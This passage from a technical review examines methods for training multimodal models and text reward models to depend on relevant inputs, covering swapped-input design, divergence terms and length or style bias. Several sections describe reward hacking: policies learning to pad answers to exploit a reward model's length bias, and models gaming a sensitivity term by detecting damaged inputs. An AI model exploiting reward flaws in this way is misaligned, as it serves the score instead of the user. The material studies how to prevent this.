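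Extra computation doesn't fully explain CPPO's gain. CPPO needs two more passes for each response and took 39% longer than GRPO, but doubling GRPO's training time raised its mean on four of the benchmarks only from 38.7% to 39.5%, compared with 40.5% for CPPO. Rezaei and colleagues report significant differences on each benchmark in the smaller geometry experiment, but the error bands reflect variation over eight sampled responses, not over repeated training runs.

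NoisyRollout (2025), a simpler method, came close, with its 7B model scoring 47.7% on the same seven benchmarks. It trains on responses to clean and moderately distorted images, without any divergence term. It also did better than PAPO in PAPO's own paper, where the 3B model averaged 50.6% with NoisyRollout, 49.9% with PAPO and 51.9% with both. So much of these methods' gain may come from training on altered images in any form, with the KL terms adding one or two points.

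### Divergence between responses and between answers

PAPO and CPPO measure divergence one token at a time, given the same preceding text, whereas the tests measure whether the final answer changes. As in Ma and Lin's experiment, a model that has already written "the base is 10 cm" can rely on its own text, so masking the diagram has little effect after that point.

The KL divergence between complete responses is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over responses sampled from the first distribution. Extracting the answer from a response can only discard information, so the divergence between answer distributions is never larger than this sum. An invariance term that drives the sum to zero therefore also makes the answer distributions match. But increasing the sum with a sensitivity term doesn't guarantee different answers, because the model can describe the picture in different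 words and still reach the same answer.

*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) adds an invariance term to reinforcement learning, a KL divergence that penalizes changes in the model's output when the prompt is perturbed. The penalty is averaged over tokens, and some versions compute it on a fixed response instead of a sampled one, so it does not strictly bound how much the answer can change. The paper leaves open whether reducing the penalty reduces the divergence between answers.

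### A test inside the reward

Scoring the final answers directly avoids this gap. *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) does this to train a model to use the order of events in a video, which models often ignore by answering from a single frame. For each question, the model writes eight responses with the frames in order and four with the frames shuffled. Let $p$ and $\tilde p$ be the proportions of correct answers with ordered and shuffled frames, respectively. If $p \ge \tilde p$, every correct response to the ordered video earns a bonus of 0.3.

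Their introduction says that the model gets the bonus only when the ordered group does better, but the formula also gives the bonus for ties. Counting ties lets the model get the bonus on questions that a single frame can answer, where shuffling shouldn't matter. It also makes the test easy to pass by luck. With groups of these sizes, a model that ignores order and is right half the time would meet the condition in 58% of cases, compared with 42% if ties didn't count.

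A bigger problem is that GRPO's normalisation cancels most of the bonus. Suppose four of the eight ordered responses are correct. Without the bonus, correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, so their advantages are 1 and −1. With the bonus, correct responses earn 1.3, but the mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. By the paper's formulas, the bonus has no effect when all correct responses earn the same reward and all wrong ones earn the same smaller reward.

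The ordering bonus has some effect when rewards vary in other ways. Video-R1 also adds a reward of 0.2 for correct responses of moderate length. If two of the four correct responses also earn this length reward, the ordering bonus changes their advantages from 1.17 to 1.14 and those of the other two from 0.81 to 0.85. The bonus can have slightly more effect on training questions with graded rewards, but most questions are multiple-choice or numerical.

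Feng and colleagues nevertheless found a benefit. Average accuracy on six video benchmarks was 56.9% with the bonus and 55.0% without it. A larger model judged that 75.0% of responses to questions about time used temporal reasoning, compared with 60.2% without the bonus. Such small changes in the advantages seem unlikely to have produced these gains. The code may compute the advantages differently from the paper, or the two short training runs may have differed by chance. The 75.0% figure is also based on what the model wrote, and a model can mention the order of events without using it. Measuring accuracy on shuffled videos before and after training would test more directly whether the model uses that order.

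In later work, *Reasoning as Intersection* (2026) uses the same reward rule alongside a reward for relying on the right frames. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retrains the Video-R1 method as a baseline and describes an alternative, ArrowRL, which shapes the reward using one reference answer to the reversed video. If ArrowRL compares each response with that reference, the reward can differ between correct responses in the same group, so normalisation would not remove it.

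*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) returns to using the comparison as a measurement, to test whether reinforcement learning changes how models use frame order. It records their performance on each item with ordered and shuffled frames, before and after training.

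## Choosing the swapped input

Video-R1 shuffles the frames of a video, which removes their order but leaves each picture intact. Few swaps are this precise. To test whether a model uses a soundtrack, a developer can silence it or replace it with noise or another soundtrack, but each option also changes things unrelated to that question. The choice of swap changed MoD-DPO's average on AVHBench by almost eight points, more than the method's lead over plain DPO.

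### What each swap keeps and destroys

The last column of the table gives the right answer once the relevant input has changed.

| Swap | What it keeps | What it destroys | Right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank (silence or a black picture) | Length and format | All content | "No" to any question about whether something is there |
| Random noise | Length and format | All content | Impossible to tell |
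| Diffusion noise | A fainter copy of the original | Fine detail first, then the rest | Unchanged at first, later impossible to tell |
| Masked patches | Intact fragments | Whatever the patches cover | Depends on what they cover |
| Another example's recording | The look or sound of real data | Every link to this example | Definite, but usually nobody has labelled it |
| Edited recording | Everything except one fact | That fact | Known |
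| Change inside the model | The recording itself | Information at chosen points in the network | Depends on what the change removes |

Diffusion noise mixes the original $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in gradually changing proportions:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

As the number of steps $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from one towards zero. How fast it falls depends on the noise schedule, so 500 steps can do heavy damage in one paper and moderate damage in another.

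### Six corruptions in MoD-DPO

Chaubey and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 Omni with the full method, MoD-DPO++, using six different ways of making the swapped copies.

| Swapped copy | AVHBench mean | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion noise, 10 steps | 72.72% | 62.16% | 83.28% |
| Diffusion noise, 50 steps | 76.92% | 69.52% | 84.32% |
| Zeros | 77.03% | 69.14% | 84.91% |
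| A random other clip | 79.03% | 71.87% | 86.18% |
| Gaussian noise | 79.93% | 73.98% | 85.87% |
| Diffusion noise, 500 steps | 80.42% | 74.50% | 86.34% |

The six rank in the same order by average score on CMM, the other benchmark. The untuned model scores 72.07% on AVHBench, so training with ten steps of noise made almost no difference. Chaubey and colleagues attribute this to the copy being too similar to the original, which distorts the KL divergence.

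The margin shows what happens in the extreme case. If the swapped copies are indistinguishable from the original, the log-ratios $\ell_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{sens}}$ both equal $\ell$, and the margin reduces to

$$M = \beta(\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which is DPO's margin. Both terms have vanished. In the sewing-machine example, the model that answers from the video and the one that answers mostly from the whirring would then get the same weight. The measured result fits this account, since training with neither term and only the language-prior penalty gave 73.88%, about a point more than ten steps of noise.

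Moderate damage can also mislead. Suppose the noise leaves a bark faint but audible. A model that can detect it will still answer "yes", and its log-ratio will hardly fall, so the sensitivity term can't distinguish it from a model that never used the soundtrack. In MoD-DPO, this only lowers that pair's weight. If training maximised the divergence directly, as PAPO does, it would reward the model for giving different answers to two recordings that a person could barely tell apart.

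Among the more thorough corruptions, the half-point difference between Gaussian noise and 500 diffusion steps is within sampling error. The 3.4-point shortfall for zeros is harder to attribute to sampling error. Most of the loss was on "yes" questions. Compared with 500 diffusion steps, zeros lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on "yes" questions and 1.4 on "no" questions, and other clips lowered it by 2.6 and 0.2. This counts against one possible explanation, that MoD-DPO gives less weight to pairs whose correct answer stays the same after the swap. Silence, like most randomly chosen soundtracks, contains no barking, so a correct answer of "no" stays "no", and the lower weight should have hurt accuracy on "no" questions.

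The experiment also uses each kind of copy for both terms, although the terms have different requirements. An invariance test is most demanding when the replacement is misleading, such as footage of a dog with a silent soundtrack, and noise contains nothing that could mislead. A sensitivity test needs a replacement that changes the right answer. Training with other clips for the invariance term and noise for the sensitivity term might outperform every row of the table, but Chaubey and colleagues don't report that combination.

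### How much of a picture to mask

PAPO divides each picture into 14-by-14-pixel squares and blacks out each square independently with probability 0.6. Wang and colleagues chose this over adding Gaussian noise because a noisy picture usually stays recognisable, even at high noise levels. Gaussian noise worked well in MoD-DPO, but that doesn't necessarily contradict their reasoning. Chaubey and colleagues list it alongside zeros and other clips, so they probably replaced the recording with noise instead of adding noise to it.

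Masking 60% to 80% of the picture worked best. Masking 60% raised the 3B model's average from 47.92% with plain GRPO to 49.26% or 49.92%, depending on the weight of the sensitivity term. Blacking out the whole picture raised it to only 48.51%, less than half the improvement, and made training collapse sooner.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a black picture encourages the model to attend to the image regardless of its content. Every black picture differs from every normal one in the same obvious way. A model can therefore increase the divergence on all questions at once by making its output depend on whether the picture is black, without reading any labels. That would also explain the early collapse, because such a rule is easy to learn.

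Random masking at 60% rarely hides an object completely. If a label in a diagram fills four squares, the probability that all four turn black is $0.6^4$, or 13%. For an object that fills ten squares, it is 0.6%. At a masking rate of 80%, the probabilities are 41% and 11%. Because a copy masked at 60% keeps fragments of almost everything, a model can't distinguish it from the original just by noticing that an object exists.

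Wang and colleagues also tried masking the most important squares. They ran each picture through DINOv2, a separate vision model, added up the attention that each square received from the others, and blacked out the highest-scoring 60%. This worked less well than choosing squares at random, and they give two conflicting explanations. They write in the main text that hiding whole objects makes the model attend to everything indiscriminately, but in the appendix that it makes the model concentrate too much on one central region.

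Their measurements don't settle the matter. They computed how evenly the trained models spread attention over the picture, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The values ranged from 0.935 to 0.953 with random masking and from 0.933 to 0.952 with targeted masking, and differed by at most 0.007 for the same model and benchmark. They also examined cases that the model trained with random masking got right and the other got wrong, and found mostly perception errors. But perception errors made up two-thirds of the GRPO model's mistakes, so one would expect them here whatever the cause.

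### Changing what the model has already seen

A developer can also leave the picture unchanged and intervene in the network that processes it. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *CFPO* that masking random pixels is too coarse to isolate the details an answer depends on. Their method works inside the attention layers, where the network represents a picture as a sequence of image tokens. Each token in the question assigns weights to the other tokens and takes a weighted average of their contents. The result is $Z = AV$, where $A$ holds the weights and $V$ the contents.

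CFPO marks the weights from question tokens to image tokens that lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. It then processes the same response again, with the average content of all image tokens, $\bar V$, in the marked places:

$$Z_{\mathrm{cf}} = \big(A\odot(1-M)\big)V + (A\odot M)\,\bar V$$

Here each entry of $M$ is 1 for a marked weight and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training maximises the KL divergence between the normal and altered outputs, so this is a sensitivity term like PAPO's but with a different swap.

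Suppose a question token gives a weight of 0.30 to the image token that shows a dog's mouth and divides the other 0.70 equally among 99 others. The mean weight is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.029, so the threshold of two standard deviations above the mean is 0.068, and CFPO marks only the mouth. The question token still gives that position a weight of 0.30, but the position now holds average image content. For any distribution of weights, at most a fifth of the image tokens can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean, so CFPO removes much less than PAPO's mask does.

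Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and compared three kinds of replacement content, reporting the mean over ten benchmarks.

| Replacement content | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No sensitivity term (GRPO) | 53.88% |
| Average of the text tokens | 53.87% |
| Noise | 55.01% |
| Average of the image tokens | 55.30% |

They argue that the image average removes specific details while still resembling the content the network normally processes there. Noise falls outside that normal range, and replacing an image with a text average disrupts the relation between image and text representations. The sensitivity term brought no improvement with the text average. The 0.3-point difference between the image average and noise is too small to support the explanation on its own.

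PAPO scored 54.59% in the same comparison, 0.7 points behind CFPO. That lead depends on the threshold, since CFPO scored 54.62% with one standard deviation instead of two, and 54.38% with three. Yu and colleagues report these figures on the benchmarks they use for their main results, so they appear to have chosen the threshold on those same benchmarks. When they added the methods to DAPO instead of GRPO, CFPO led PAPO by 1.25 points.

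In the printed formulas, the mask covers only the question's tokens, so the response tokens can still get the original content directly from the picture as the model writes its response. Unless the code extends the mask to those tokens, the altered run hides much less of the picture than intended. The printed KL divergence formula also has the same inverted ratio as PAPO's.

CFPO removes content precisely, but it chooses that content using the model's own attention, which may be on the wrong part of the image. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the question asks for the words below a conspicuous "HW7" on an athlete, and the baseline models answer "HW7". If CFPO's model also attends mainly to "HW7", the method removes that text and rewards the model for depending on it. Only the reward for a correct final answer discourages this dependence.

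### Recognising damage instead of reading content

A more basic weakness of a sensitivity term built on damaged inputs is that the model can satisfy it by detecting the damage. Suppose the silent-dog question comes with a swapped soundtrack of pure noise, and compare two models using invented probabilities of "yes". The first uses the soundtrack properly and is uncertain when it is noise. The second answers "no" to every clean soundtrack and "yes" whenever it detects noise.

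| Model | Silence | Noise | Real barking | KL, silence to noise | Loss on real barking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listens | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.49 nats | 0.11 |
| Detects noise | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.99 nats | 3.00 |

The divergence is four times as large for the model that ignores barking. A sensible model is uncertain when given noise, and this uncertainty produces only a modest divergence. The last column gives $-\ln P(\text{yes})$ on a clip with real barking, which clearly shows the second model's failure.

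Researchers who debug image classifiers encountered a related problem earlier, which Jain and colleagues called missingness bias in 2022. A debugging tool may black out part of a picture to test whether that part mattered. But pixels can't be absent, so the classifier also responds to the black patch, and the tool may attribute that response to the missing content.

Detectable damage can't fully explain the results above, because white noise is as easy to detect as silence, yet it did three points better in MoD-DPO. MoD-DPO is also partly protected by its stop-gradient, which keeps training from directly adjusting the model's output on a damaged recording. Training therefore has little opportunity to teach a special response to noise. PAPO does train on the masked copy, and its poor results with a black picture are the closest thing to evidence that models exploit this weakness. A direct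 test would measure how a trained model responds to natural swaps that weren't in its training, such as real barking after training with noise.

### Requiring the right change

If the developer knows the correct answer for the swapped input, training can ask for that answer. In the dog example, the loss on the clip with real barking would be

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{yes}\mid a', v, x),$$

where $a'$ is the soundtrack with barking. Unlike a KL term, this loss falls only as "yes" becomes more probable, and it can never fall below zero. SymMPO and Ma and Lin's four combinations use labels in this way.

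Someone has to make the swaps and check the labels. Yu and colleagues criticise DeFacto and CF-VLM, two methods built on curated counterfactual data, for depending on laborious supervision and AI-generated content. The amount of work varies widely by task. Adding a known bark to a soundtrack is easy, whereas changing one length in a geometry diagram means redrawing the figure and solving the problem again.

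Edited inputs can also contain traces of the editing. If every clip with inserted barking has a faint click where the new sound begins, a model could learn to answer "yes" whenever there is a click. A developer can guard against this by making neutral edits with the same tools, for instance by inserting birdsong and keeping the answer "no". The click then appears with both answers, so it no longer helps the model predict the right one.

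Ma and Lin's design has a similar safeguard. Two of the four combinations pair an image with a soundtrack from another clip. The answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other, so noticing the mismatch doesn't help the model guess. Most of MoD-DPO's training clips are also mismatched, so a soundtrack from another clip looks like ordinary training data. Unlike the other five corruptions, this swap replaces all the content without leaving obvious damage, but Chaubey and colleagues didn't label the new answers.

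### Who decides what is irrelevant

Every method so far depends on a judgement about which inputs are relevant. PAPO treats the whole picture as relevant to every question and every token. CFPO bases the judgement on the model's attention. MoD-DPO can base it on the wording of the question, because its training questions follow fixed templates such as "Is the {object/event} making sound in the audio?" or instructions to describe only the video. A user who asks "Is there a dog?" doesn't specify an input, so both the picture and the sound may be relevant.

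The templates determine which recording matters, but they don't ensure that the label is right. In one worked example from GPT-4o's instructions for sorting objects into visible and audible ones, the description mentions chewing and a man looking at a bicycle. The list of visible things includes "man", but the sample answer puts him out of view. The chewing may have come from somebody else, but the pipeline's rules would still make "no" the correct answer to "Is the man visible in the video?" GPT-4o may have repeated this kind of mistake in the dataset, and the later automatic check may not have caught it.

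Even with perfect labels, an input labeled "irrelevant" can still be useful. In the earlier invented figures, 80% of clips with a visible dog contain barking, and 5% of clips without one do, so barking multiplies the odds that a dog is visible by 16. If half of all clips show a dog and the picture is too dark to make anything out, a model that uses the soundtrack will be right about whether a dog is there 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfectly invariant model. In a well-lit clip, the soundtrack adds almost no information, so ignoring it barely reduces accuracy.

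This is why Chaubey and colleagues set the invariance weight below the sensitivity weight. Unlike in most videos that people record, however, a bark in their mismatched clips carries no information about the picture, because the sound comes from a different file.

A small invariance weight is a crude compromise because it applies equally to dark clips, where the soundtrack is useful, and clear ones, where it is mainly a source of error. An alternative is to reduce the weight on clips where the model's answer remains uncertain when it receives only the relevant recording. The risk is that a model that is poor at interpreting images would also give uncertain answers on clear clips, and training would then leave its reliance on sound unchanged.

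## Reward models that should ignore length and style

A reward model for text reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. Developers want that score to depend on whether the answer is correct and useful, not on its length, formatting or tone. These irrelevant features are part of the answer itself, so they are harder to replace than a soundtrack. Because the output is a single number, the invariance and sensitivity tests both compare two scores. Padding an answer without adding content should leave its score unchanged, and making one of its facts false should lower it.

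### How length gets into the score

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 700,000 preference pairs from public datasets. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 60% of the pairs. A Bradley–Terry reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would fit these pairs best by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

Other surface features, including tone, can affect the score in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks and overlapping wording as well as length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, and all of them preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a wrong answer that began "I'm not entirely sure". In the hard setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark that *BiasReducer*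 (2026) also uses, the better answer always has the plainer style. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score close to chance in this setting.

Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and a reward model gives 0.4 for padding but only 0.2 for the right date (invented scores).

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Original: "On 9 November 1989" | 1.0 |
| Padded: the same date, restated over three sentences | 1.4 |
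| False: "On 9 November 1991" | 0.8 |
| False and padded | 1.2 |

The reward model ranks a true answer above a false one whenever the two are equally long, but it ranks a padded false answer above a short true one. A benchmark that only compares answers of equal length would not reveal this problem.

Training a language model on these scores makes the bias much larger. Under the objective with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds between two answers by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their scores. A 60% majority in the labels can produce a difference of 0.4, which multiplies the odds of the padded answer by about 55 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model pads 10% of true answers, the best policy then pads about 86% of them.

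Four approaches try to remove the 0.4 reward for padding and keep the 0.2 reward for the right date. All four also train on ordinary labelled data. The paraphrase approach uses individually scored answers, and the others use preference pairs. The table shows which differences their additional terms or examples constrain.

| Approach | Padded minus original (should be 0) | Original minus false (should be positive) |
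|---|---|---|
| Pair answers with unrelated questions | Not directly | Not directly |
| Edit the facts, and also use unrelated questions | Not directly | Pushed up |
| Train paraphrases to similar scores | Pushed towards 0 if the paraphrase is padded | Not directly |
| Match scores across lengths | Only on average over many answers | Not directly |

### Pairing answers with unrelated questions

RRM assumes that preference labels are caused both by how well each answer serves the question and by artefacts, such as length, that depend on the answers alone. If the better answer is always the longer one, we can't tell from the labels which of the two caused them. Liu and colleagues therefore pair questions with answers written for other questions.

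For each question, the method combines the question's own two answers with the four answers to two other questions, drawn at random. These six answers form 14 new pairs. In eight of them, only one answer belongs to the question, and the method labels it as chosen even if labellers originally rejected it. In the other six, neither answer belongs to the question, and the method labels the pair a tie.

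RRM reads both answers together and predicts the probability $p$ that the first is better. The target for a tie is one half, and the usual cross-entropy loss is then

$$-\tfrac12\log p - \tfrac12\log(1-p) = \log 2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big((\tfrac12,\tfrac12)\,\|\,(p,1-p)\big).$$

The ties thus act as an invariance term, which is smallest when the model has no preference between the tied responses. To limit the amount of data, Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept only those on which its probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original data gave 2.4 million pairs.

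Both reward models were trained from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, mean accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain, from 51.5% to 65.6%, was on "Chat Hard", a set of conversations with subtle differences. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

Liu and colleagues then used the reward models to prepare data for DPO. Gemma generated five answers to each prompt, and the best- and worst-scoring answers became the preference pair. The table gives the tuned models' win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. ODIN is an earlier method that separates length from quality inside the reward model.

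| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

With RRM, the tuned model's answers were 29% shorter, and its raw win rate rose by only two points. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points, mostly because the model got similar results with fewer words. ODIN, which addresses only length, achieved more than three-quarters of that 19-point gain.

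The ties made almost no difference, although they are the only examples that train the model to give equal scores. The eight other pairs probably account for most of the effect because they already balance length. Originally chosen and originally rejected answers are equally common among the winners and losers, so length no longer predicts the label. Like Kaushik and colleagues' revised premises, these pairs include cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

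None of the new pairs compares the padded answer with the original under the question about the Berlin Wall. A reward model could therefore give 0.4 for padding when an answer is on topic and nothing for padding when it is off topic. It would still rank on-topic answers above off-topic ones and treat off-topic answers as ties, so it would fit all 14 kinds of new pair. Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on these pairs removes the causal effect of artefacts on the preference, but this rule is a counterexample. The shorter answers in the table suggest that real networks do not fully learn this rule, perhaps because ignoring length everywhere is simpler.

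*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found that pairing answers with unrelated prompts was effective. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens the prompt's influence on the reward more directly, by measuring how well a model can predict the prompt from an answer. It reports a 3.6% gain on RewardBench for a nine-billion-parameter model.

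### Edits that should change the score

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that adds a sensitivity test. Crome assumes that an answer's true reward depends only on the question and a few quality attributes, such as factuality and relevance. It treats everything else as spurious, without requiring anyone to list the spurious attributes.

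Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, first names the relevant attributes. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible, and the better version becomes the chosen answer. From the original answer about the Berlin Wall, it could produce the false one. For invariance, Crome borrows RRM's idea and puts both original and edited pairs under unrelated questions, labelled as ties. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two scores in a pair. The intended loss is

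$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The printed version has an extra minus sign in the second sum, which would push tied scores apart. This must be a misprint, since the text describes the term as bringing $\Delta$ close to zero.

Training on the edited pairs can make padding less harmful without removing the reward for it. If training raised the value of the right date from 0.2 to 2, a padded answer with the wrong date would score 1.6 less than the original, even with the 0.4 it gains for padding. But a padded answer with the right date would still score 0.4 more than the original, so a policy would still learn to pad.

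Srivastava and colleagues trained all three reward models in the table from Gemma-2-9B-IT on the UltraFeedback dataset, using the design that reads both answers together. The table shows each model's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Chat Hard | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
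| Mean | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

More than nine-tenths of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety and reasoning. On Chat Hard, which includes polished answers that miss the point, the lead is 1.3 points. When the models score each answer separately, Crome is 3.3 points behind RRM on Chat Hard. The edits appear to have taught the model more about recognising errors than ignoring style.

Edited answers can also carry artefacts. If every worsened answer came from Gemini, a reward model could learn to penalise Gemini's writing. This risk is realistic because Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models favoured or penalised the styles of particular language models, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in the strongest cases. Crome makes edits in both directions, so Gemini's wording appears in both chosen and rejected answers. But an improved answer may be longer, because clear explanations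 take more words. Srivastava and colleagues therefore reuse the edited pairs as ties, although a reward model could still learn to value length when an answer is on topic and ignore it otherwise.

Their theoretical result does not cover this case. It shows that the edits help a simple model find the true causes of quality even among very many spurious features, but it assumes that improving an answer doesn't change its spurious features.

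### Paraphrases with similar scores

Srivastava and colleagues also tried treating paraphrases as ties but warned that a rewrite can accidentally change the content. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, rely entirely on paraphrases. They draw no causal graph and assume only that a paraphrase deserves the same score as the original.

The reWordBench benchmark applies 28 changes to RewardBench that should not affect which answer is better. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, for example, the chosen solution always has its result in a box, while the rejected one always has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

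To train a sturdier model, Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each answer $y$ in a dataset of human-scored answers. With $\tilde y$ as the paraphrase and $s$ as the human score, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10. For comparison, they also trained a model on the paraphrases as ordinary examples with the same human scores. That approach already contains a weak invariance penalty. If the model gives the answer a score of $a$ and the paraphrase a score of $b$, then

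$$(a-s)^2+(b-s)^2 = 2\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-s\right)^2 + \frac12\,(a-b)^2.$$

The difference $a-b$ has a weight of one half here, compared with 10 in the explicit penalty. This helps explain why both approaches made reward models more robust and why the explicit penalty worked better. Garg and colleagues also found that an explicit penalty worked better, in their case with identity terms.

The next table compares the penalised model with one that had standard training, on RewardBench's original answers and on the altered ones.

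| Category | Standard, original | Penalised, original | Standard, altered | Penalised, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty improved accuracy on altered answers in three of the four categories but lowered accuracy on original answers in all four. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the two narrowed. On Chat Hard, it shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7, but more than half of that change came from the drop in accuracy on original answers.

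If the standard model's extra accuracy came from cues such as the boxed results, losing it may not matter. Wu and colleagues take roughly this view and treat the altered answers as the better measure of quality. But Llama may also have changed the meaning of some answers when it paraphrased them. If it turned "9 November 1989" into "November 1991", the penalty would shrink a score difference that should grow.

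### Matching scores across lengths

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoid rewriting answers because it is hard to say what a 100-word answer would have been at 50 words. They assume that length can influence the labels directly, and that the part of an answer unaffected by length is statistically independent of it. Under these assumptions, a counterfactually invariant reward model must give scores with the same distribution at every length, although a model can meet this condition without being invariant.

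They sort the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by length and penalise differences between the bins:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy that Veitch and colleagues used. A conditional version compares these distributions separately for chosen and rejected answers.

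This penalty does harm when long answers really are better on average. Suppose they deserve 0.5 more on average because they more often cover the whole question, and the model also gives each of them 0.4 for length alone. If the model closes the resulting 0.9 gap by subtracting 0.9 from every long answer, the padded true answer about the Berlin Wall drops from 1.4 to 0.5, below the short false one at 0.8. The conditional version allows long answers to win more often, but it still assumes that long winners deserve no higher scores than short winners.

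Some recent reward models overcorrect in this way, although their developers tried to remove length bias by curating the data instead. Fein and colleagues tested this with school mathematics problems, each with a correct solution of about 171 words, a longer version of it of about 477 words and a wrong solution of about 184 words. A model without length bias would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often at both lengths. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the longer solutions, but several newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was long.

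Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model with pairs much like the original and padded answers above. They average the network's internal activations over long correct solutions, subtract the average over short ones and scale the result to a direction $p$ of length one. They then remove that direction from every activation $h$:

$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

Among answers to the same prompt, this reduced the mean strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction on open-ended prompts required finding a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

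Wang and colleagues tested their penalty on language models tuned with PPO. In plots of many training runs, both versions achieved higher win rates over the starting model than an ordinary reward model with an explicit length penalty.

Another of their tests shows how much the result can depend on the data. They filtered reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as comedy, then trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. On film reviews, the conditional version removed 60% to 79% of the resulting bias, but mean accuracy fell from about 74% with the ordinary reward model to 59%. The unconditional version removed only about a third of the bias but raised accuracy to 88%. On Yelp reviews, both versions raised accuracy above 94%, and the conditional one usually left less bias. Wang and colleagues don't establish the reason for the trade-off on film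 reviews.

### From reward benchmarks to tuned models

The DPO results show that RRM's gain on RewardBench carried over to a tuned model. The evidence for Crome is less direct because its main downstream test, best-of-N selection, involves no tuning. Gemma generated up to 32 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. With 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 21.9% of the time, with ties in the rest. The figures against RRM were almost the same, at 45.5% and 22.0%. This suggests that RRM was hardly better than the ordinary reward model in that test, although it was clearly better in the RRM paper's own experiments.

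Wu and colleagues used their penalised reward model to pick the best of 64 answers and, in a separate test, fine-tuned a language model on the picks. The resulting answers beat those from the standard reward model up to 59% of the time, and the overall result held under stricter control for length. Yet the penalised model had scored lower than the standard one in every category of the original RewardBench, the usual benchmark, so a developer relying on it would have chosen the worse reward model.

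Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain why a benchmark can't show whether correcting a reward model will improve the language model trained with it. The benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, while a language model in training moves towards whatever new answers the reward model favours. They prove that a correction can get identical benchmark results in four cases that differ only in the starting model, and still lead to four different outcomes after training. The tuned model may improve without gaining a new bias, improve but gain one, exchange one bias for another without improving, or get worse. Knowing the true quality of every benchmark answer would not help to tell these cases apart.

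They also produced such an exchange by using GRPO and a recent reward model to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with and without a penalty for each token. The table gives means over four runs.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

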